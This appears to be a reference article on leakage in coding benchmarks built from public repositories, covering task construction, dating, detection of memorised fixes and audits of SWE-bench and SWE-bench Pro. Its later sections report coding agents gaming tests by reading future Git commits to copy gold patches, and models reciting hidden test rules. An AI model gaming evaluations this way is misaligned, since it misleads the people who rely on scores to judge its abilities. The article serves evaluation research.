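# Data leakage in coding benchmarks built from public repositories

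## How coding benchmarks are built from public repositories

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. The best-known ones now test coding agents, which are programs in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it submits a solution. Writing hundreds of realistic tasks by hand is expensive, so many benchmark builders take them from public software projects, where people have reported and fixed bugs for years. Each fixed bug comes with a description of the problem, a working solution and, in well-kept projects, tests that fail without the fix and pass with it.

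The solution, though, is also public, so a company may have trained its model on it, or the agent may come across it while working. Leakage is any route by which information about a task's solution, or about the hidden tests that decide the grade, reaches the model under test. A score raised by leakage overstates how well the model would do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Checking whether leakage could have happened requires knowing how builders make the tasks and which dates they attach to them.

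### Commits, issues and pull requests

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change to them. Most projects use Git, which stores this record as a chain of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the files, with a message, the name of the person who made it and a pointer to the previous commit. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so even a small change produces a different identifier. The chain can split into branches, usually one for the version under development and others for older releases that still receive fixes.

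Many public repositories are hosted on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug in one opens an issue, a public page that describes the bug and lets people discuss it. Some projects call these pages tickets and keep them on their own sites. To fix the bug, a contributor commits a change on a separate branch and opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept the change. Anyone can read the proposed code once the pull request is open. Reviewers comment, the contributor revises the change, and if the maintainers are satisfied, they merge it into the project's main branch. People who install the software as a finished package don't get the fix until the next release.

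Programmers record a code change as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. In coding benchmarks, a model submits a patch as its answer.

### From a merged fix to a benchmark task

Most later benchmarks adapt the method introduced in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *SWE-bench* collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. A pull request qualified if the maintainers had merged it, its text or commit messages named an issue that it resolved (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and it changed the project's tests. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 16,914 of the collected pull requests and 850 of the finished tasks.

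Software then takes each qualifying pull request apart:

1. The titles and descriptions of the linked issues become the problem statement. Jimenez and colleagues leave out any comment that someone wrote after the pull request's first commit, since it might discuss the solution.
2. The commit on which the contributor built the change becomes the base commit, the snapshot of the repository that the agent receives.
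3. A script splits the contributor's change by file path. Edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path form the test patch. Everything else forms the gold patch, which serves as the reference solution.
4. The script runs the tests in the edited test files twice, before and after applying the gold patch. Tests that go from failing to passing enter a list called FAIL_TO_PASS, and tests that pass both times enter PASS_TO_PASS. If no test changes from failing to passing, the builders drop the task.

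The agent gets the problem statement and the repository at the base commit, and must write its own patch without seeing the two lists of tests. Software called the harness hands out the task and grades the result. When the agent finishes, the harness resets the repository to the base commit, adds the test patch, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The agent solves the task only if every test on both lists passes. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests check that the bug is gone, and the PASS_TO_PASS tests check that the patch has broken nothing else. A model's pass rate is the share of tasks it solves, usually on the first attempt. In the median SWE-bench task, the gold patch changes about 15 lines in a codebase of nearly 400,000, and there are one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

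Because the tests come from the same pull request as the solution, they can depend on names that the contributor made up. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove such tasks by searching the test logs from before the fix for two Python errors, ImportError and AttributeError, which typically appear when a test uses a function or class that does not exist yet. A test that passes a new option to an existing function causes a TypeError instead, so the filter misses it. On these tasks, a model that has seen the fix has an advantage that programming skill cannot replace, because it may already know the names the tests require.

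For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues keep a mirror of each project with its full history, branches and tags, made after the maintainers had merged the fixes. Checking out the base commit restores the old files but leaves the later commits, including the fix, in the copy unless someone deletes them.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Some SWE-bench tasks turned out to be unfair or impossible. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them for vague problem statements and for tests that reject correct solutions. Three people labelled each task, and 68.3% of the tasks were removed because at least one person reported a serious problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks, from the same 12 projects as SWE-bench. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that Django accounts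 for nearly half of the tasks and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after the audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI set out to make tasks that were harder and less likely to leak. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public tasks, 858 kept private as a holdout for later comparison with the public set, and 276 from the private code of startups. They start from pairs of consecutive commits, in which the older is the base and the newer contains the fix. People then rewrite the problem statement and list for the agent any function or class names that the tests depend on. The average gold patch has 107 lines across four files.

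For the public and held-out parts of SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues chose only projects under copyleft licences, which let anyone reuse the code if they share what they build from it on the same terms. They expect AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. They may be right, but the code is as easy to download as Django's. The startups' code is better protected because outsiders cannot access it. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later reported a different problem with the benchmark, estimating that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Hyrax, a vendor, dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026 in its blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026).

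### The dates attached to a task

To judge whether a model's training data could have included a fix, researchers compare the task's date with the model's training cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, the data includes little or no material. The fix for a task dated after the cutoff should not be in the training data, but a task has several dates, which complicates the comparison.

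Someone opens an issue, and a contributor uploads a first version of the fix to a server where others can read it. The maintainers merge a later version. Weeks or months later, they release the software with the fix and describe the change in the release notes. Benchmark builders then publish the problem statement, the gold patch and the tests together in one download. Finally, someone tests a model on the benchmark. The model's training cutoff can fall anywhere in this sequence before that test, and the later it falls, the more copies of the answer the training data could have included.

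SWE-bench stores one date per task, in a field called `created_at`, which records when the contributor opened the pull request. Jimenez and colleagues used it to compare pass rates by year. Builders who work from commits alone have to use the dates inside Git, which are less reliable. Each commit carries an author date, for when somebody first wrote the change, and a committer date, for when somebody made this version of the commit. Git normally takes both from the clock of the computer it runs on, so a wrong clock gives a wrong date, and a user can also set either one by hand. When a maintainer merges through GitHub's website, GitHub's server can supply the committer date. Neither date shows when the commit became public, since a contributor can commit a fix in March and push it in June.

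Ordinary project work widens the gaps between these dates. Contributors often rebase a branch, replaying its commits on top of a newer snapshot of the project. Git keeps each commit's author date but gives it a new committer date and identifier, so code that was public in August can carry a committer date from the following January. Maintainers also backport fixes by copying them from the main branch to the branch of an older release. Each copy is a separate commit with its own identifier, so a builder who checks whether a repository contains the fix by searching for the original identifier will miss the copy. A pull request can also stay open for months while reviewers ask for changes, so the first draft may be public long before the merge date, and the final code may be written long after the opening date.

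### One task's timeline

The dates can be far apart, as in the SWE-bench task django-14725. The task concerns Django's model formsets, which are web forms for editing several database records at once. Developers wanted an option that would let visitors edit existing records without adding new ones. Tim Graham opened the Django ticket for this request, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, on 26 January 2016.

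One day later, Rav (2016) proposed an option named `can_create` in a mailing-list post of the same title. That May, Graham attached a test that demonstrated the problem. The ticket was then inactive for three years. On 1 July 2019, Parth Patil took it over and announced an `edit_only` mode, and on 19 July he linked pull request 11580. *GSoC Task 6* (2019), a blog post, explains that change and includes the code of the method that implements it. The post's URL contains the date 13 June 2019, five weeks before Patil linked the pull request that the post cites, so either the date is wrong or somebody edited the post later.

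The 2019 pull request stalled after reviewers asked for improvements. On 2 August 2021, a contributor signing as Vlad linked a new one, number 14725, based on Patil's patch. A reviewer noticed that it lacked a proper test, and the suggestion was to take one from the 2019 pull request. Vlad kept extending the option to more functions until December. Mariusz Felisiak committed the result on 28 January 2022, with Patil as co-author. The option was released in version 4.1, whose release notes are dated 3 August 2022 (Django, 2022). SWE-bench followed in October 2023, and SWE-bench Verified, which includes the task, in August 2024.

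According to OpenAI, the hidden tests require an option named exactly `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. The name is hard to guess. Rav had called the option `can_create`, and within hours of the merge another developer, Matthias Kestenholz, wrote on the ticket that `can_add` might be better. An agent that used either of those names would fail even if its code were otherwise correct. The most important date for this task is therefore when `edit_only` became public, which was July 2019 at the latest.

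The table below shows the verdict each choice of date would produce for four hypothetical models with different training cutoffs. "Exposed" means the date falls before the model's cutoff.

| Training cutoff | By issue (26 Jan 2016) | By pull request (2 Aug 2021) | By merge (28 Jan 2022) | By release (3 Aug 2022) | What was public by the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | exposed | safe | safe | safe | The request, one test, the name `can_create` |
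| End of 2019 | exposed | safe | safe | safe | Patil's `edit_only` patch and pull request |
| End of September 2021 | exposed | exposed | safe | safe | Also an unfinished version of the final fix |
| End of March 2022 | exposed | exposed | exposed | safe | The merged fix |

In the row for the end of 2019, the task wrongly passes under three of the four dates, since working code with the right name had already been public for five months. In the row above, the task is wrongly ruled out under the issue date, since nobody had yet proposed `edit_only` on the ticket. For the September 2021 cutoff, neither passing the task nor ruling it out is quite right, because Vlad had not yet written the parts of the fix that reviewers asked for that autumn.

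Jimenez and colleagues suggest keeping SWE-bench fresh by adding new tasks as new models appear. In one passage they propose using issues that users open after a model's training date, and in another, pull requests from after that date. These rules give different results for django-14725. The pull request rule would admit the task for the model with the 2019 cutoff, even though the answer was already public. The issue rule would reject it for that model, but also for the 2018 model, which had little to gain from what was public. A better rule would use the date on which any version of the fix first became public, but SWE-bench has no field for that date, and in this case it can be found only by reading the whole ticket.

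Exposure gives a model a chance to learn the answer, but the page may not have been in its training data, or the model may not have retained it. At least one model did have that chance, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled `edit_only` while working on django-14725 and dated its introduction to around Django 4.1.

Training leakage, which many papers call contamination, happens through the data a model was trained on. Run-time leakage happens during the test, through files, repository history or the network. An early training cutoff does not prevent run-time leakage. Even a model whose training data ended in 2015 could copy the fix for django-14725 if the harness left the later commits in the model's copy of the repository or let the model search the web.

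## What models remember of benchmark fixes from training

Companies seldom publish their models' training data, so outsiders usually have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular fix. The evidence they can find depends partly on the form the fix took in the training data.

### How a fix enters the training data

People who assemble training data for code models download public repositories in bulk and usually keep only each project's latest files. A fix is then a few lines among hundreds of thousands, and nothing marks them as the answer to an issue. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined The Stack v2, the largest public collection of this kind, whose data ends in September 2023. It contains all 12 SWE-bench Verified projects and the gold patches of 78.9% of the tasks. For about 3% of the tasks, the fix survived only in older copies of the code.

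Some model developers also train on full commit histories, which pair each fix with a message about the bug. Issue threads and pull requests may add rejected drafts of the fix, while release notes name a new option without showing its code. The most direct source is a copy of the benchmark, which links each problem and its fix to a task ID. A model trained on that copy might reproduce the patch when given only the ID, while a model trained only on repository files might reproduce the corrected function without connecting it to any issue.

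### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI first noticed leakage in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, the task that depends on the name `edit_only`. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, GPT-5.2 identified the snapshot as "4.1 dev 2022". It wrote that the option was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code might predate it. It then chose to implement the feature, noting that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI traces the recollection to Django's release notes, but the option is also in Django's later source code, and a recollection this vague could have come from either.

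To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could use what had worked so far to reword its questions, change the other model's general instructions or write the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strong cases, and staff reviewed the examples chosen for publication.

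The published examples, one per model, differ in what they prove:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID django-11099 and a request for the task text and patch. It returned the correct change, which makes two username patterns end in `\Z` instead of `$`, with the right file and line numbers. Nobody can work out line numbers from a bug's ID, so this is the clearest case of the three.
- **GPT-5.2** received the ID django-11451 and most of the issue's title, which asks Django to skip a database query when a login has no username. It supplied the file, the method and the exact new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition too early in the method, before the code that looks for the username under another field. Its version would reject a login that supplies an email address instead of a username.
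- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The fix for this task, astropy-13236, deletes those lines. They were therefore in Astropy's files before the fix, and they are in the copy that every agent receives. Reciting them shows that the model knew the old code, which is weaker evidence than knowing the fix.

OpenAI concludes that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, so the audit can't be used to rank the models or estimate how much of the benchmark had leaked. The same procedure found rarer and milder cases of leakage on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch.

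A model that reveals a fix after 15 turns of prompting might not use it in an ordinary test. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave the same three tasks to a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, without coaxing. The model solved each task in five separate sessions, with its output set to be as repeatable as possible. For the two Django tasks, the five patches for each were byte-for-byte identical and matched the gold patch closely or exactly. The model wrote them in about five seconds, without analysis or seeing the repository, and they passed the tests. For astropy-13236, the model analysed the problem first and wrote a different patch each time, so Song reclassified the task as ordinary reasoning. That fits OpenAI's weak evidence for this task. Song tested only nine tasks in all. Both Django fixes change just two lines, so some of the repetition may reflect how few ways there are to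 write them.

### Tests that demand unstated details

A capable model can probably fix a clearly described two-line bug with or without leakage. Recall matters more when the tests require something that the problem statement leaves out. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforce one particular implementation. For example, the tests for pylint-4551 import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so they crash on a working solution that uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests check functionality beyond what the description covers. For example, the pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three issues, but the agent is shown only one.

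*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looks across whole benchmarks for tests that reject correct fixes. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge on a four-point scale whether correct fixes would all pass if competent developers wrote them from the description, without seeing the tests or the original fix. A task counts as overspecified when both models give it a 3 or 4. On tasks that people had already assessed, the two models caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In django-16667, for instance, a date field crashes when someone enters a very large year. The tests accept only a fix that returns the string "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify what to return.

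The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solve 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. To check whether the tests caused this gap, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests' unstated requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Looser tests also let more bad patches pass, but only 29% of failed patches passed when the model was made to loosen the tests of unflagged tasks.

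A model that remembers "0-0-0" can therefore outscore a model that programs better but doesn't remember it. How often this happens is unknown. Agents may have solved some flagged tasks by following a project's conventions or by luck, and Aggarwal and Hu do not try to distinguish these cases from recall.

Giving the agent the required names, as SWE-bench Pro does, removes the advantage of having memorised them. But these hints come from the reference solution and can reveal part of it, a problem that *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines.

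### Naming the faulty file

Other researchers look for leakage by withholding information that a model should need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name a file changed by the fix for an issue, given only the issue's text and the project's name. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 69% of other SWE-bench tasks and 59% of newer issues from three of the same projects. No model exceeded 53% on issues from pandas and PyTorch, two popular projects outside SWE-bench. When issues that mention the file were excluded, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 46% on pandas and PyTorch.

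Leakage would explain this pattern, but so would other differences between the sets. Annotators had already removed vague issues from SWE-bench Verified, and a clearer issue makes the file easier to guess. Liang and colleagues used the earliest pandas and PyTorch tasks they could find, so a model that knows how those projects are organised today may name a file that did not exist at the time.

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also occur in the real fixed function (a token is a word or part of one). Claude Opus 4 reached 35.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while the highest result on tasks from outside SWE-bench was 18.2%. However, the same output overlapped by 28.8% with the function before the fix,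 so most of what the model reproduced was code that the fix had not changed.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2026), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a similar way. They compared SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, an older collection of bugs, and with two monthly sets from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps getting new tasks. They tested the models with the issue alone and with the issue plus a list of the project's files. The two models performed similarly, so the table shows only Claude 3.5.

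| Tasks | Issue only: all files right | Issue only: at least one right | With file list: all files right | With file list: at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

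Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column of results, where the score on SWE-bench Verified is five times the score on BeetleBox. That score requires naming every file, which gets harder as a fix touches more files, and they do not report how many files the fixes in each set change. When one correct file is enough, the SWE-bench Verified score is less than double the BeetleBox score. When the model is given the file list, SWE-bench Verified has no lead over the January 2025 tasks, contrary to their statement that results on SWE-bench Verified are always better. Without the list, it still leads by about 30 to 39 percentage points when one correct file is enough. This lead shows that Claude 3.5 had learned these projects unusually well, but not whether it had memorised the tasks or only how the projects arrange their files.

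### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding from a model's output whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest methods use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text on average. A model should predict text it was trained on better than new text, but it also predicts routine code well whether or not that code was in its training data. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier perplexity-based detector for code benchmarks was right only about 40% to 50% of the time, no better than chance.

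Zhao and colleagues combine perplexity with other clues. They train a second model, called a shadow model, on half of a benchmark. They then compare its answers on the half it was trained on and the half it wasn't, measuring how closely the code resembles the reference solution, how often it passes the tests, and its perplexity. They train a classifier on these differences and apply it to the model under suspicion. On StarCoder-7B, an older model with public training data, the classifier found over 65% of 108 programming exercises known to have leaked.

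That still leaves up to a third undetected, and the examples were complete exercises rather than small changes to large projects. The shadow model had just been trained on its half of the benchmark, which may leave stronger traces than one page in a huge training set. The method also needs the probability of each token, which some commercial services don't provide.

Training on repository fixes is even harder to detect. Wu and colleagues tried four standard detection methods on three models with known training data, and all four did about as well as chance on SWE-bench Verified. The gold patch for astropy-12907, for example, replaces the value `1` with the variable `right`. A change that small barely affects the probability a model assigns to the surrounding code.

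### Removing the exposed tasks

Because of these failures, Wu and colleagues switched from testing whether a model had memorized a fix to checking whether the fix could have been in its training data. They do this with a tool called BenchChecker.

It first tests whether a project was in the training data. It finds snippets that recur within the project but contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. The model sees the beginning of each snippet and has to produce that word. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability P₀, the probability of at least k successes in n independent attempts is

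p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. With P₀ at 0.1, for instance, 6 or more successes in 20 attempts would happen by luck about 1% of the time. BenchChecker also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words. Every closed model that Wu and colleagues examined appeared to know every project in SWE-bench Verified, so this stage excluded nothing there.

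BenchChecker's second stage, which does not involve the model, searches the project's files as they stood at the model's training cutoff for the gold patch, allowing for small rewrites. If the patch is there, the task counts as exposed. On models with public training data, this method correctly identified 97.9% of the exposed SWE-bench Verified tasks and mislabelled about 10% of the unexposed ones as exposed.

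Wu and colleagues then removed the exposed tasks and recalculated the scores of submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They report that the relative drop in pass rate was 42.5% for a model from 2023 and 5.2% for one from 2025, and conclude that newer models generalise better. The table also shows the drop in percentage points and the drop that would remain if the kept tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, both calculated from their counts.

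| Model (release) | All 500 tasks | Kept tasks | Relative drop | Drop in points | Drop at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% of 132 | 42.5% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% of 129 | 29.4% | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 68.2% | 58.9% of 141 | 13.7% | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Doubao-Seed (May 2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% of 174 | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
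| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% of 149 | 10.3% | 7.4 | 4.1 |

o3 loses about as many points as GPT-4 did, but its relative drop is smaller, largely because its score is three times as high. Doubao-Seed loses 5.2%, while the other 2025 models lose between 8.7% and 14.7%. Part of the loss comes from difficulty, since tasks that take a person one to four hours make up 14% of the tasks kept for Doubao-Seed but 8% of the benchmark. A real decline since 2024 remains after adjusting for this, although so few tasks are left that chance alone could easily move a pass rate by three points.

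A bigger problem is that the tasks BenchChecker keeps are not new to the models. Most SWE-bench Verified fixes date from before 2023, and nearly all the models except GPT-4 have training cutoffs in 2024 or later. For these models, BenchChecker keeps a task mainly when the project has since removed or rewritten the fix. The models may still have seen the fix in an older copy of the code, a commit, an issue thread or the benchmark itself.

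### Recited exercises and hidden rules

Researchers at GAIR and Xinxu AI describe the opposite trend in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). They tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one new question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the answers.

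Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was the most extreme case. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises from 2021, including the reference solutions and a spelling mistake, "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74%, and models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced less than 10%. An exercise counted only if the description and the solution both matched in full, apart from spacing and capital letters, so guessing can't explain the result. The experiment covered 20 benchmarks, none of which consists of repository fixes.

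To estimate the effect on scores, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* introduces the Anti-Hack score, which marks every recited example as wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last among the four models, and its HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.7. These figures assume that the model could not have solved any recited example by itself, which is surely too harsh for simple exercises. The adjusted score can also be too high, because leaked examples that the model did not recite still count in its favour.

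The same researchers repeated two studies of finished models. One was MaxxBench, in which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written coding tasks. The pass rate of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the changed versions, and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have overfitted to the original tasks, or the changed tasks may be harder. *ALIAS* (2026), a study of formal software specifications, similarly notes that renaming can lower scores because the new names are harder to work with, as well as because the model can no longer use what it memorized. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 DeepSWE prompts leave out a requirement that most passing solutions ignore. A changed test might enforce one of these requirements, which could also lower pass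 rates.

The other study provides better evidence of recall. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 23% of its attempts, the model referred to rules that appear only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule, which it would not do if it had inferred the rule from the file.

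*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repetition in which an automatic judge found possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while Kimi K3.1 Pro was working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the numbers rose to 34 of 66 and 6 of 66. Some of these may be good guesses, such as the singing ranges of four choir voices, which any harmony textbook contains. Guessing is a less likely explanation in another task, where the model was calculating a radioactivity measurement. It rejected a correction that it thought might be physically right, citing an instruction that the task does not contain, and the hidden test accepted the result.

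### Whether the two findings conflict

BenchChecker's results cover bug fixes and models released up to August 2025. The recitations and hidden rules come from 2026 models and other kinds of tasks, so both trends could be real. Leakage can also increase while its effect on scores shrinks, because a stronger model can solve more tasks without it.

Worse leakage could improve a model's result on BenchChecker's measure. If a company trained a model on a copy of SWE-bench Verified, the model would have seen all 500 patches, including those for the tasks that BenchChecker keeps. Removing the other tasks would barely change its pass rate, so it would appear to generalise well. The small drops for recent models therefore show only that having the fix in a project's current files makes less difference than it used to, and are not good evidence that leakage has stopped mattering.

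### What recall says about a score

When a model reproduces a detail it could not have guessed, such as a line number or a typo, it has almost certainly seen a source that contains it. If the model reproduces nothing, that is much weaker evidence that it hasn't seen the fix, because a different prompt might have worked. A model can also remember and use a name from a patch without being able to recite the whole patch.

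How much exposure raises a score varies with the task. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, twelve models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct from memory than on the others when given answer choices, and 14.5 points higher without the choices. Some of those questions may be both easier to remember and easier to answer. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), where agents run experiments in simulated laboratories, Claude Fable 5.2 did no better on tasks whose published source it could name.

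Exposure to a repository fix in training doesn't guarantee that a model will solve the task. Wu and colleagues found 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that all ten leading submissions failed, even though the fix was in the project's files at the training cutoff. In 16 of these tasks, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place.

The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so if the model solved all of them through recall, they added 6.2 points to its score. Leakage may have helped with easier tasks too, but the model could have passed those through skill, memory or both. To separate the two, researchers need models that differ only in whether they saw the answer, which they can create by deliberately adding leaked tasks to the training data.

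## How an agent can find the fix during the test

Even if a model can't recall a fix from training, the agent can submit it after finding a copy during the test. Copies are often available in the project's history, which the test harness may supply along with the code, and on the web. Agents can search both with the tools they need for ordinary programming. This run-time leakage is easier to measure than recall from training, because researchers can remove the copies, run the same model again and compare the scores.

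### Why later commits survive a checkout

Checking out the base commit leaves the later commits in place because Git keeps every commit in a database inside the repository, and a checkout only copies files out of it. This lets a programmer go back to last year's version to study a bug and then return to the current one.

An agent can find later commits most easily through branches and tags, which are names attached to commits. Git can follow pointers from a named commit back through the earlier ones, so a single name created after the fix, such as a later release's tag, can expose everything between that release and the base commit. A downloaded repository also has a second set of names, which record where the branches stood on the server. These remain if a benchmark builder deletes only the ordinary branches.

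The fix can remain in the repository even after every name is deleted. Git logs the commits that each branch has pointed to, so that users can undo mistakes. If a builder downloaded the newest version of a project and then moved back to the base commit, the log may list the newest version too. Some operations also leave temporary pointers behind. A commit that no name or log entry points to stays in the database until Git's clean-up removes it, and by default the clean-up keeps recent ones. Git can list these commits, so an agent doesn't need to know their identifiers.

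To keep agents from finding the fix in the repository's history, a benchmark builder has to remove everything that came after the base commit, not just the commit that contains the gold patch. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* that the same edit can appear in a merge, a release or a copy on another branch, and that a commit message can reveal where the fault was without showing any code.

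### How the problem surfaced in SWE-bench

In 2025, an issue on SWE-bench's GitHub page reported that agents were reading future commits during SWE-bench Verified runs, even though the maintainers had code that they believed hid those commits. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet was repairing version 5.2.4 of pytest, a tool for testing Python code. It found that later versions had already fixed the bug and concluded that it should apply the same fix.

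The maintainers replied that the flaw affected a tiny fraction of runs and left the overall trends unchanged. But they had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs, so the claim is weakly supported. They also said that only recent models seemed to exploit the flaw, and suspected that the models had learned to do so in training.

Developers train coding agents on repository tasks by rewarding patches that pass the tests, so an agent that copies the fix from a later commit earns the same reward as one that works it out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing later commits and other files that could expose the reference solution from the training environments for this reason.

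SWE-bench's maintainers fixed the flaw in two steps, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 post from the code-editor company Cursor. Pull request 471 removed future commit history from the benchmark's images, the packaged file systems in which agents work, and pull request 533 added more clean-up in early 2026. Neither could change images that people had already downloaded, and Cursor's own copies predated the first fix.

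The flaw also survived in related benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) used image-building code that removed later commits only from Python projects. For projects in other languages, the code disconnected the repository from its server but left the local history intact. SWE-bench Pro, whose public images come from a different builder, had the same problem. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, repaired its own copy and warned in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the official images in Harbor, the framework it used to run the tests, might still be vulnerable. Published scores on the same benchmark can therefore come from different environments, only some of which contain the answers.

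### Scores with later history removed

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services ran the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks twice, first in the official images and then in images with all later history removed. The working files were identical and the internet was off in both runs. They also searched the agents' transcripts for cases where a model displayed the exact commit containing the gold patch and then solved the task. The table covers nine of the 13 commercial models.

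| Model | Official images | Later history removed | Drop in points | Displayed the fix and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 | 5.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 | 4.32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.37% | 45.82% | 0.55 | 1.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15% | 50.10% | 0.05 | 0.90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 | 0.65% |
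| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | -0.50 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57% | 57.45% | 1.12 | 0.00% |
| Grok 4.2 | 51.57% | 51.02% | 0.55 | 0.00% |

Three models lost more than three points. The other ten models' scores changed by about one point or less, which could easily be chance, because each score in the official images has a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

The last two columns don't have to match. GPT-5.4 displayed the fix in more tasks than it lost, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks without seeing it. Opus 4.6 lost more tasks than its transcripts account for, perhaps because the search missed any fix the model saw through a different commit or view of the history. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the last column as a lower bound.

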